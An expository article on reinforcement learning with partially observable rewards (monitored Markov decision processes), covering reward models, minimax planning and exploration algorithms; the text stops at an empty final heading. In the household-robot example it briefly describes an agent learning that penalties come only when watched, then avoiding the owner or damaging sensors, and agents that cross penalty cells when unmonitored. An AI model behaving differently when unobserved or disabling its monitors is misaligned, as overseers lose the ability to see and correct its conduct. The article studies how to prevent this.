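# Learning from rewards that are only sometimes visible: how reward models overgeneralise and what pessimistic optimisation can do about it

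## How an agent can be judged on rewards it does not see

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers usually assume that the agent sees the reward after every action, which is a safe assumption in games and simulators but often fails elsewhere. For example, the reward may come from a person who is busy or from a sensor that covers only part of a building. The agent's behaviour matters just as much when the reward is hidden.

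*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal model of this situation. In a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), a separate process called the monitor determines when the agent sees the reward it has earned. The agent can learn a reward model from the rewards it sees and use it to predict the ones it doesn't. Whether this works depends on how closely the hidden rewards resemble the visible ones, and an agent that cannot tell may do better to plan with low estimates of the hidden rewards.

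### States, actions and returns

Suppose a household robot washes dishes, waters plants and carries buckets. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). The *state* records what is relevant about the present, such as where the robot stands, which dishes are dirty and whether the floor is wet. In each state the robot chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the robot earns a reward, say +1 for a clean plate and −1 for water on the floor. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. At the start the robot knows neither these probabilities nor the rewards.

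A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards they bring, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a clean plate on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the agent "myopic".

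The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Running across the kitchen with a full bucket may bring the next reward sooner and still have the lower Q, because a spill is likely two steps later. For the best policy the action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, take as their starting point:

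Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. An agent that knows Q\* takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, estimates Q\* by moving the left side a little towards the right side after every step. This update requires r.

### Adding a monitor

Now the owner goes out. The robot spills water and receives no reward r. Parisi and colleagues, whose household example this is, warn that the robot could learn two wrong lessons. It could conclude that spilling is acceptable. It could also learn that bad scores come only when it is observed, and start to avoid the owner or damage the sensors.

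A Mon-MDP has two parts, an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment is the household task described above, with state sᵉ, action aᵉ and reward rᵉ. The monitor has a state sᵐ (the owner is in or out, a sensor's battery is full or flat), an action aᵐ (call the owner, or don't) and a reward rᵐ, which might be a small penalty for interrupting the owner but may also be zero or positive. The monitor's next state can depend on the environment's state and action as well as on its own, so the robot may be able to see its environment reward by carrying the dishes into a room with a camera.

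At each step the robot sees both states and picks both actions. It does not see rᵉ directly. A *monitor function* takes rᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ and returns a *proxy reward* r̂ᵉ, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "not observed". The robot's goal is nevertheless to maximise the expected value of

(r₁ᵉ + r₁ᵐ) + γ(r₂ᵉ + r₂ᵐ) + γ²(r₃ᵉ + r₃ᵐ) + …

with the true environment reward in the sum, whatever the proxy was.

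So the monitor changes what the robot sees but not the reward it receives. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a paper on exploration in Mon-MDPs, gives a small example in which an agent can press a button to make its rewards visible, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell without pressing the button and collect a reward that the agent never sees. An ordinary MDP is a Mon-MDP with one monitor state, one monitor action, a monitor reward of zero and a proxy that always equals rᵉ.

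Because rᵉ depends only on the environment's state and action, what the robot learns about spills while the owner watches still holds when the owner is away. Parisi and colleagues consider two ways to try to get the same result without a monitor. The first treats the owner's reaction as a delayed reward, so that a robot that spills something at noon is penalised at six. The reward then depends on a long history of past actions, and if the floor dries before the owner returns, the penalty never comes. The second merges the monitor's state into the environment's, so that "spill while watched" and "spill while alone" become separate situations, and only a carefully built bias in the robot's representation would connect them.

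### Truthful and ergodic monitors

An optimal policy exists in every Mon-MDP, since the sum above is well defined whether or not the agent sees its terms. Whether the agent can learn that policy depends on the monitor. A monitor is *truthful* if the proxy reward is always either the true environment reward or ⊥. This excludes a monitor that always shows zero. It also excludes one that clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning, because clipping would give a flooded kitchen the same proxy reward as a puddle.

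When rewards are random, truthful feedback can still be biased. If an owner comments only when the dishes turn out well, every comment is true, but the robot's average of them will be too high. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) rules this out in its formal definition, which requires the visible rewards for a state and action to average out to the true mean.

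A monitor is *ergodic* if a robot that explored forever would see the reward for every environment state and action again and again, under at least some monitor state and action. Parisi and colleagues prove that a robot converges to an optimal policy if it fills in each missing reward with the average of those it has seen for the same environment state and action. Their proof assumes that the monitor is truthful and ergodic, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the robot can get from any combined state to any other. Kazemipour and colleagues consider ergodicity too strict an assumption for real tasks. Sensors have blind spots, and a human supervisor may never be available in the evening.

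### When no amount of experience is enough

If the monitor never shows the reward for some state, many different reward functions fit everything the robot could ever observe. Parisi and colleagues make this precise, and Kazemipour and colleagues tidy the definition. Two Mon-MDPs that differ only in their environment reward are *indistinguishable* if, under every policy, every finite sequence of observations (states, actions, proxy rewards, monitor rewards) has the same probability in both. This relation sorts such Mon-MDPs into classes, and a robot can never find out which member of a class it is in.

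A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if one policy is optimal for every member of its class, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable Mon-MDP is *hopeless* if its class contains every possible environment reward function, so experience cannot rule any of them out. This happens when the monitor always returns ⊥.

Parisi and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate a problem that is neither solvable nor hopeless. One cell shows a reward of +1, the top middle cell always shows ⊥, and the others show 0. The best policy walks over the top middle cell if it is worth +1 and goes round it if it is worth −1, but the agent sees ⊥ in both cases, so the grid is unsolvable. It is not hopeless, because the agent can still learn that crossing the zeros to reach the +1 is better than wandering among them forever.

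No learning algorithm can be optimal in every member of an unsolvable class. A learning algorithm is a rule that chooses the next action based on the observations so far. Given the same history in any two members of the class, the algorithm's next action and the observation that follows have the same probabilities in both. Each history therefore has the same probability in both members, and so does each policy the algorithm might settle on. If the algorithm reached an optimal policy in every member, that policy would have to be optimal for all of them at once, and an unsolvable class has no such policy.

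An algorithm can be optimal on a particular grid by luck, for example by starting with the right policy and never changing it, but it will be wrong in some other member of the class. More time or computing power does not help, because the argument does not depend on a limit on either.

The two papers define an unsolvable Mon-MDP slightly differently. Kazemipour and colleagues call a Mon-MDP unsolvable if even one environment reward can never be seen. The original definition, from Parisi and colleagues, also requires the hidden reward to affect which policy is best. If the robot collects a hidden reward on its first step whatever it does, that reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the problem is still solvable under the original definition.

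### Planning for the worst case

For unsolvable Mon-MDPs that are not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues propose that the agent choose the policy with the best worst case. This is a minimax objective:

π\* = the policy π that maximises [ min over m′ of the expected return of π in m′ ]

where m′ ranges over all the Mon-MDPs that the agent cannot distinguish from its own.

Kazemipour and colleagues reduce this to an ordinary planning problem. They assume that rewards have a known lower bound. Lowering a hidden reward cannot raise any policy's return, so the member of the class in which every never-visible reward has its minimum value is the worst case for every policy. The minimax-optimal policy is the optimal policy for that member, and they give an algorithm that learns it. If the agent can eventually see every reward, the class has only one member and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal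 one.

In one illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if the chest is on the left.

How much reward the robot loses through this caution depends on the task. Suppose the household robot has two routes to the kitchen, where a reward of +1 ends the task. The short route crosses the study, where the robot never sees its reward, and reaches the kitchen on the second step. The long route takes four steps along the corridor and earns nothing on the way. The hidden reward for crossing the study, h, can be anywhere between −1 and +1. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth h + 0.9 and the long one 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the short route is better whenever h is above roughly −0.17. But the short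 route's worst case is −0.1, so the minimax-optimal robot takes the corridor. If h is +1, that choice earns about 1.17 less than the short route would have.

The agent would go through the study under a different rule, which minimises the largest possible shortfall against the better route. That shortfall is 0.83 for the study and 1.17 for the corridor. The impossibility argument gives no reason to prefer either rule. Parisi and colleagues offer the minimax objective as a starting point and acknowledge that researchers still dispute how best to act under uncertainty. The case for this objective seems strongest where a hidden reward could be disastrous and the known alternative is tolerable.

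### Neighbouring problems

Hidden rewards are different from hidden states. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* defines it, the agent cannot use the underlying state to choose its actions. A robot that is unsure which room it is in because its camera is fogged faces a POMDP. The robot in a Mon-MDP knows that the floor is wet and lacks only the owner's score. It can therefore navigate, keep track of which situations nobody has scored, and return to them when the owner is home. A task can have both hidden states and hidden rewards.

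A reward of zero also differs from ⊥. In a sparse-reward task, such as a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, the agent sees a zero at almost every step, and each zero is the true reward. A common remedy for sparse rewards is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In a Mon-MDP, such a bonus may help the agent find places where it can see its reward, but it cannot replace a reward that stays at ⊥.

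The most closely related setting is probably active reinforcement learning, in which the agent loses a fixed amount of reward, c > 0, each time it asks to see a reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of clinical trials, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it takes an expensive test. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, are motivated by the cost of human labour. Rewards that the agent does not ask to see still count towards its total, as in a Mon-MDP. But Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent sees the reward as soon as it asks, and that it can ask only about the action it has just taken.

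In active reinforcement learning, an agent can always see the correct reward by accepting a penalty. An agent that can revisit every state therefore never faces an unsolvable problem, but it has to decide when the information is worth the penalty. For the simplest version, with a fixed set of options and no changing state, Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to request rewards for a while and then stop permanently. A Mon-MDP does not guarantee that the agent can see the reward. Observing it may take a long sequence of actions, the request may fail, and some rewards may never be visible.

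The word "hopeless" was already used in the theory of partial monitoring, which generalises the multi-armed bandit, a problem of repeated choice without a changing state. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, describe a partial-monitoring game by two tables that the learner knows in advance. For each combination of an action and a hidden outcome, one table gives the loss and the other gives the symbol that the learner sees instead of the loss. In their spam-filter example, labelling a message "spam" or "not spam" incurs a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, but the feedback is the same whether the label is right or wrong. A third action, "don't know", incurs a loss of c and reveals the truth. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, give a more recent example, in which a service answers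 prompts with a cheap language model and learns whether an answer was right only if it pays to query a stronger one.

Researchers grade these games by regret, the learner's loss beyond that of the best single action in hindsight. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted games with two outcomes into four classes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all finite games. Over n rounds, the best achievable regret is zero in *trivial* games, grows roughly as √n in *easy* ones and as n^(2/3) in *hard* ones, and grows in proportion to n in *hopeless* ones. For n = 10,000, these growth terms are 100, about 464 and 10,000. The spam filter game is hard if c > 1/2 and easy if 0 < c ≤ 1/2. Without the "don't know" action it is hopeless, because no feedback distinguishes the two remaining actions.

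"Hopeless" covers more in partial monitoring than it does for Mon-MDPs. A game is hopeless if there is any pair of competing actions that the feedback cannot compare, even if it can compare others, so the nearest equivalent is an unsolvable Mon-MDP. A larger difference is that an action in one round of a bandit does not change the situation in the next, whereas the household robot's action changes where it stands next, and it may take twenty steps to reach a place where it can see a reward. As far as Parisi and colleagues know, Mon-MDPs are the first form of partial monitoring for sequential problems.

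### Function approximation and uncertainty

The impossibility argument assumes that a hidden reward could take any value, whatever the visible ones are. That assumption suits an agent that keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. But tables soon become impractical. Twenty plants, each wet, half dry or dry, have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a function f(x, θ), often a neural network, which computes its output from features x of the state and has far fewer adjustable numbers θ than there are states. An agent can use such a function for its action values, its policy or a *reward model*, which predicts rᵉ from sᵉ and aᵉ. Training adjusts θ using the rewards the agent sees, and because all states share θ, the predictions for other states change too. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot that nobody ever monitors while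 it waters the plants, but that receives bad scores for spilling water at the sink. A table would have no score for spills among the plants. A network may correctly predict that they are bad too. It may also extrapolate wrongly from monitored to unmonitored states, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call *overgeneralisation*.

How to treat a doubtful prediction depends on why it is doubtful. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. For example, an agent that carries a bucket in the same careful way every time will still sometimes spill it. More data improves the agent's estimate of the odds but does not remove the randomness. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the errors function approximators make on unfamiliar inputs to this second kind. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can reduce it by going to the unfamiliar state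 and trying things out. Where the monitor always returns ⊥, the agent learns nothing more about the reward there, however many times it visits.

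## Agents that can ask to see their reward

When the monitor returns ⊥, a Q-learning agent has to substitute a number for the missing reward or skip the update. Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling ⊥ in small problems where the agent can see any reward by asking for it. Only the agent with a reward model found the best policy in every problem. Mohammedalamen and Bowling later used neural networks instead of tables, and the agent with a reward model again did best.

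### A chain of three states

Parisi and colleagues start with three states in a row, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one move and +2 on the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C earns +1 and −1, for a total of 0, so an agent with γ close to 1 should move back and forth between B and C. On each move the agent can ask to see its reward without a penalty, and if it doesn't ask, it sees ⊥ instead.

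Suppose the agent reads ⊥ as zero. If it asks on the move that earns +2 but not on the move that earns −10, the A–B loop appears to be worth +2. Selective asking also raises the apparent value of the B–C loop, but only from 0 to +1, so the agent settles on the A–B loop and loses 8 on every round trip.

Asking every time doesn't help if the monitor is untruthful. A monitor that clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1 turns the −10 into −1 and the +2 into +1. The agent then sees one +1 and one −1 in both loops, so it has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

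### Five ways to handle a missing reward

The main experiments use a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the top left cell and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns +1 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps. The grid comes in three versions:

- *Simple*: on each step the agent can ask to see its reward, for a monitor reward of −0.2. Every cell except the goal gives 0.
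- *Penalty*: the same, except that some cells give −10.
- *Button*: the penalty cells remain, but the agent cannot ask directly. It switches the monitor on or off by walking into the bottom wall from the bottom right cell. While the monitor is on, the agent sees every reward and pays 0.2 per step. Each episode starts with the monitor on or off at random.

Under the best policy, the agent walks to the goal, avoids the penalty cells and never asks to see its reward. In Button, it also switches the monitor off on the way if the monitor was on at the start. The agent can't learn this policy just by following it, because it has to see some rewards first. In the button task from *Beyond Optimism*, the agent still needs to press the button even when rewards elsewhere on the grid are informative.

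Parisi and colleagues ran each method 100 times from different random seeds, with γ = 0.99. Within 10,000 steps each method always converged to the policy shown here:

| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Asks when entering the goal | Crosses penalty cells without asking | Switches the monitor on, crossing penalty cells on the way |
| Skip the update | Asks on every step | Asks on every step | Moves at random while the monitor is off |
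| Two Q-functions, joint choice | Optimal | Optimal | Walks into a wall in the starting cell |
| Two Q-functions, sequential choice | Optimal | Optimal | Leaves the monitor on |
| Reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The agent that counts ⊥ as 0 repeats the mistake from the chain. Entering the goal looks worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the agent asks to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't, so it asks. Entering a penalty cell looks worth −10 − 0.2 = −10.2 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't, so it walks across without asking.

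Other constants fail too. If ⊥ counts as −10, the agent asks all the time because every unobserved step appears to carry a large penalty. If ⊥ counts as +1, the agent never asks and never goes to the goal. With γ = 0.99, an endless walk at +1 per step has an apparent value of 100, while reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

An agent that skips the update when it can't see the reward learns only from true rewards, but it also learns only about actions that include asking. All other actions keep their initial values. Parisi and colleagues started the values at −10, so actions that included asking soon looked better and the agent asked on every step. When they started the values at +1, no experience could lower the values of actions without asking, so the agent moved at random and never asked. In Button, the agent learns nothing while the monitor is off.

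Skipping updates also discards the monitor reward, which the agent always sees. Two of the methods therefore keep separate action values: Qᵉ for the environment reward, updated only when that reward is visible, and Qᵐ for the monitor reward, updated on every step. Qᵉ depends only on the environment's state and action, so a reward of −10 that the agent sees while asking also lowers the value of the same move when it isn't asking. Keeping separate values is enough to solve Simple and Penalty, but the agent still needs a way to choose one action from the two sets.

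In the joint version, the agent takes the pair of actions with the highest Qᵉ + Qᵐ. But each function gives the value of acting to maximise that function alone from then on, and the agent cannot follow two plans at once. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with another chain. The agent starts in the middle. One end gives an environment reward of 1, the other gives a monitor reward of 1, and reaching either ends the episode. Going to either end has a total value of 1 + 0 = 1. Staying put has a value of 0.99 in both functions, because the agent could still collect that function's reward one step later. The sum is 1.98, so the agent stays in the middle forever and collects nothing.

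Something similar happens in the top left cell of Button when the monitor is on. Qᵉ is highest for moving down, along the safe path. Qᵐ is highest for moving right, across the penalty cells, because that ends the episode and the 0.2 charges sooner, and Qᵐ doesn't include the −10 penalties. Their sum is highest for moving up or left, into the wall.

In the sequential version, the agent first picks the environment action with the highest Qᵉ and then the best monitor action to go with it. Parisi and colleagues prove that this works, under the same conditions as for the reward model, if the Mon-MDP is *invariant*, meaning that some optimal policy is also optimal for the environment reward alone. Button isn't invariant, because switching the monitor off takes an environment action, walking into the bottom wall, that doesn't help the agent earn environment reward. The agent therefore walks to the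 goal with the monitor on.

### A table of average rewards

The method that solves all three grids has a single Q-function and a table R(sᵉ, aᵉ) of average environment rewards. When the agent sees a reward, it updates a count N and the average for that environment state and action:

N ← N + 1

R ← [ (N − 1) · R + r̂ᵉ ] / N

If the robot has seen two scores for a certain spill, averaging −1, and then sees −0.7, the new entry is (2 × (−1) − 0.7)/3 = −0.9. When the agent sees ⊥, it leaves both numbers as they are. On every step, whether or not the reward was visible, it updates

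Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ R(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s and a include the monitor's state and action, and the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new one. R has no entry for the monitor, so the agent cannot learn that a penalty cell is harmless when nobody is looking. And because Q covers both kinds of reward, there is only one plan to follow.

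The proof that this method converges to an optimal policy has four steps:

1. *The agent sees every environment reward infinitely often.* It can get from any combined state to any other, and it never stops exploring altogether, although the probability of a random action falls towards zero. It therefore tries every action in every state again and again. Because the monitor is ergodic, the reward for each environment state and action is visible on infinitely many of those tries.
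2. *Each entry of R converges to the true mean reward.* The monitor is truthful, so the numbers that go into the average are real rewards. Parisi and colleagues cite the central limit theorem here, but the result they need is the law of large numbers. The step also requires that the visible rewards aren't a biased sample.
3. *Planning with R becomes equivalent to planning with the true rewards.* The return is a sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so only the mean of each reward matters. Finiteness helps here as well. With finitely many entries, there comes a time when all of them are within some small error ε of the truth, and from then on no policy's value is off by more than ε/(1 − γ).
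4. *Q-learning finds the optimal values.* This is a known theorem. It requires learning rates that shrink slowly enough to add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any initial error, but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, so that noise dies out. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies both conditions.

In their experiments, Parisi and colleagues kept α at 1, which breaks the condition in the last step. This seems harmless on the three grids, because taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Only the rewards can be noisy, and R averages them.

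The proof also doesn't bound how long learning takes. Kazemipour and colleagues list this as a limitation of the early Mon-MDP algorithms, whose guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite experience. Parisi and colleagues measured the delay by comparing the reward model with an "oracle", a Q-learning agent that sees every reward but is still penalised for asking. In Simple, the oracle needed 97 steps on average to reach an optimal policy and the reward model needed 160. In Button, the figures were 612 and 662. When they added a little random noise to the rewards, the agent had to see each one several times, and the figures in Button rose to 5,640 for the oracle and 11,312 for the reward model.

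Monitors that are harder to use slow learning down further. In one task, five monitors take turns at random. Asking the active one reveals the reward but carries a penalty of 0.2, while asking any other gives 0.001 and reveals nothing. Until the agent has seen the +1 at the goal, its best known option is to keep asking an inactive monitor and collect 0.001 per step. With noisy rewards, the agent using a reward model needed about 56,000 steps, compared with 23,000 for the oracle, and in three of 100 runs it didn't reach an optimal policy within 100,000 steps. In another task, the monitor starts each episode switched on, has an 80% chance of staying on at each step, and stays off once it switches off. Here the agent using a reward model failed in three of 100 runs even without noise, within a limit of 10,000 steps.

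Parisi and colleagues blame the exploration method. The agent sometimes acts at random, whether or not it can see its reward. It would do better to try new actions only when the monitor is on.

### From tables to networks

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested whether these results carry over to a task too large for a table. The environment is a room of 10 × 10 cells with eight plants in random positions. A plant is fully dry, partially dry or wet, and all eight start fully dry. The agent can move in four directions, stay where it is, or water the cell it is in. Watering a dry or partially dry plant earns +1 and makes the plant one level wetter. Watering a wet plant earns −1, and pouring water on the floor earns −0.2. On each step there is a 5% chance that a random plant becomes one level drier. An episode lasts 100 steps.

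Mohammedalamen and Bowling count more than 10²¹ states, treating the eight identical plants as distinct. If swapping identical plants doesn't count as a new state, about 10¹⁷ remain, still far too many for a table.

The agent receives as input an 11 × 11 window of cells centred on itself, with six numbers per cell. Three encode the type of plant, and the others mark the agent, the dryness level and the walls. When the agent is in a corner, much of the room lies outside this window, so strictly speaking the task has some hidden state as well as hidden rewards.

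Two neural networks replace the two tables. The *reward network* takes the environment state and action and predicts rᵉ. The *Q-network* takes the environment and monitor states and outputs one value for each combination of an environment action and a monitor action. Both have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the window, which makes it easier to recognise a dry plant wherever it stands.

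Both networks learn at the same time, from a store of up to a million past steps:

- The reward network trains only on steps where the agent saw its reward. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and that reward.
- The Q-network trains on all steps, including those with ⊥. Its target is the predicted reward plus the monitor reward plus γ times the best next value, as in the tabular update. It uses the prediction even where the true reward was visible.

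This way of training a Q-network is called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Mohammedalamen and Bowling chose it because researchers understand it well, and they don't claim it is the best algorithm for Mon-MDPs. The convergence proof doesn't cover DQN, because the proof relies on separate table entries and on visits to every state, and the agent will only ever see a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁷ states.

### Paying to be monitored

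In the first experiment, the agent can ask to see its reward on any step for a penalty of 0.2, as in the Simple grid. The best policy waters the plants when they need it and never asks. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared the reward model with two of the earlier methods, one that counts ⊥ as 0 and one that ignores steps with ⊥. They ran each with 10 random seeds for 10 million steps.

The reward-model agent soon stopped asking, and its return came close to an estimate of the best possible one. The other two converged to worse policies. Mohammedalamen and Bowling summarise each run by the area under its training curve, which is larger for an agent that learns faster or ends up with a higher return. With both learning rates at 0.0001, the mean areas were:

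| Method | Area under the training curve | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 20.00 | 19.81 to 20.18 |
| Count ⊥ as 0 | 14.27 | 13.63 to 14.73 |
| Ignore steps with ⊥ | −0.96 | −1.51 to −0.46 |

Those were the best settings for the first two methods. Ignoring ⊥ did slightly better at another setting, where it reached −0.91. The paper doesn't explain the scale of these areas, so they are more useful for comparing methods than as amounts of reward.

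The reward model's lead depends on reasonable tuning. With both learning rates at 0.005, its area dropped to 5.51, well below the best result for counting ⊥ as 0. The simpler methods, as described, don't use a reward network, so that network's learning rate shouldn't affect them. But when that rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.005 and the Q-network's rate stayed the same, the area for counting ⊥ as 0 fell from 14.27 to 9.71, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The runs may vary more than the intervals suggest. Even so, neither method came near 20 at any setting.

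The experiment is a fairly easy test of generalisation. The agent can ask to see its reward anywhere in the room, so the reward network trains on the same kinds of situations in which the agent later uses the network's predictions. The network has to handle new arrangements of plants, but rewards for every kind of plant and every part of the room could have appeared in its training data.

In longer runs, the agent's return began to fall after about 6 million steps, and it resumed asking to see its reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect *plasticity loss*, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. They call the evidence preliminary and didn't test any remedies.

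### Which agents keep asking?

In the tabular experiments, the agent that counts ⊥ as 0 asks only when it expects a reward larger than the fee, and the agent that ignores ⊥ asks on every step. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report the opposite for their networks, where the agent that counts ⊥ as 0 asks all the time and the agent that ignores ⊥ asks only when it waters plants. Their 2025 preprint has the same description.

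It's hard to see how the switch to networks would cause this. When ⊥ counts as 0, moving to another cell is worth −0.2 if the agent asks to see its reward and 0 if it doesn't, while watering a dry plant is worth 0.8 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that maximises these numbers should ask only when it waters, whether it stores its values in a table or a network.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the other agent's selective asking to its learning only from visible rewards. But all of its training data come from steps on which it asked and received the 0.2 penalty, so it could not learn from them that moving without asking avoids the penalty. Unlike a table's values, a network's values for actions without asking can drift, because they depend on layers that change when it trains on the other actions. This drift could in principle produce any pattern of asking, but it would be quite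 a coincidence if the pattern matched the plants.

The scores don't fit the description either. Asking on all 100 steps lowers the return by 20 per episode, or about 12.7 after discounting. If the areas are measured from a return of zero, they are proportional to the average return, so the agent that counts ⊥ as 0 averaged about 71% of the reward-model agent's return. A gap of 12.7 at that ratio would require the reward-model agent to average around 44, but an episode offers only 16 useful waterings at the start and, on average, at most five more as plants dry out.

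If the agent that counts ⊥ as 0 asks only when it waters, asking reduces its reward by roughly 3 or 4 per episode, which fits its score much better. An area slightly below zero is plausible for an agent that asks on every step and also waters imperfectly. The most likely explanation is that the two descriptions in the paper are swapped, and that both agents behave much as they did on the small grids. This is an inference from the scores, and rerunning the published code would settle it.

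## A grid with rewards that can never be observed

An agent that can ask to see any reward will learn what each action is worth if it asks often enough. Kazemipour and colleagues designed a small grid, Bottleneck, in which some cells never show their reward, whatever the agent does. They used it to test Monitored MBIE-EB, an algorithm that looks for the minimax-optimal policy, the one with the best worst case. The agent still has to explore to find the observable rewards, but the usual ways of exploring fail near the hidden ones.

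### The task

In Bottleneck, the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and its moves never fail. Staying on the treasure chest earns 1 and staying on the gold bars earns 0.1; either ends the episode. Moving onto the snake earns −10. Moving into a cell marked ⊥ also earns −10, but the monitor always returns ⊥ instead of that reward. Every other action earns 0, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

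The monitor works as in the Button grid. While it is on, the agent can see the other rewards but loses 0.2 per step. The best policy is again to switch the monitor off if necessary and walk to the goal, here by the shortest path that avoids the snake and the ⊥ cells.

In one version, the monitor shows the reward on every step while it is on. In another, it shows the reward on only 5% of those steps, so the agent incurs an average penalty of 4 for each reward it sees. The chest's reward takes especially long to learn because staying on the chest ends the episode. The agent gets one chance per episode to see the +1, so it needs about 20 such episodes with the monitor on.

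The hidden cells give −10, the lowest reward in the grid. The worst case is therefore the actual case, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal policy.

### Why optimism fails

Many exploration methods rely on optimism. The agent overestimates the value of actions it knows little about, so it tries them. If an action turns out to be bad, the agent sees a low reward, lowers its estimate and tries other actions.

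Strehl and Littman published an algorithm of this kind in 2008, called MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). It adds a bonus of β/√N to the average reward of an action, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and β is a constant. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. The square root reflects how quickly an average becomes more accurate with more data.

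In a Mon-MDP, the agent learns about a reward from trying an action only if the monitor shows that reward, so N has to count the rewards seen. For a ⊥ cell, this count stays at zero. MBIE-EB keeps an action's value at a high starting level until the agent has seen its reward at least once, so the agent goes back to the ⊥ cells forever. Kazemipour and colleagues confirmed this by running MBIE-EB on two versions of the grid. It did as well as their own algorithm when the monitor could show the rewards of the ⊥ cells, but the agent never stopped visiting those cells when the monitor couldn't.

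Even when rewards are observable, optimism can also keep an agent from seeing them. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows this with a button task, in which a small coin lies close to the start and a large coin lies at the far end of a corridor. Suppose the agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. Pressing the button carries a penalty and the large coin is farther away, so the agent takes the small coin without pressing the button and sees ⊥. Its estimates don't change, so it does the same in the next episode.

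Posterior sampling, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. The agent draws one MDP at random from those that fit its experience and acts optimally for it. If pressing the button is suboptimal in all of them, the agent never presses it.

### Directed-E²

Parisi and colleagues respond by separating exploration from reward altogether. Their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation or Directed-E², counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, whether or not it saw a reward. States and actions here include those of the monitor. On each step, the algorithm picks the least-visited pair of state and action as a goal and computes

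β_t = log t / N(goal)

where t is the number of steps so far. If β_t is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q.

To find its way, the agent learns a *successor function* for every pair, which gives the expected number of future visits to that pair, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns each function by Q-learning, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the pair and 0 for everything else. It can always see this reward because it knows where it is. The drawback is memory use, since a task with 500 pairs needs 500 tables of 500 entries each.

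The share of time spent exploring falls towards zero. By step t, the agent has set out for any one pair at most (log t)/β̄ + 1 times, where β̄ is the threshold. If each trip takes a bounded number of steps on average, the total exploration time grows only as log t. But the decline can take a long time. With the threshold of 0.01 that Parisi and colleagues used, an agent at step 10,000 still explores unless it has visited every pair more than 900 times. In their experiments, it often kept exploring after its estimates implied an optimal policy.

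Directed-E² nevertheless did much better than the five other exploration methods Parisi and colleagues tested, with 100 runs per task. It was the only one that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor.

The convergence proof assumes that the agent can see every environment reward under some condition, but in Bottleneck it can't. When the agent sees ⊥, it uses a reward model whose entries start as random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The entries for ⊥ cells never change, however often the agent visits them. If the entry for staying in one of these cells is +0.05 and γ = 0.99, staying forever looks worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, or five times the treasure, so the agent goes there and loses 10 per step.

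If every entry starts at −10 instead, the same algorithm learns to avoid the ⊥ cells and converges to the minimax-optimal policy. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that the earlier paper didn't mention this. The starting values determine the result here, whereas they would only affect the speed of learning if the agent could see every reward.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

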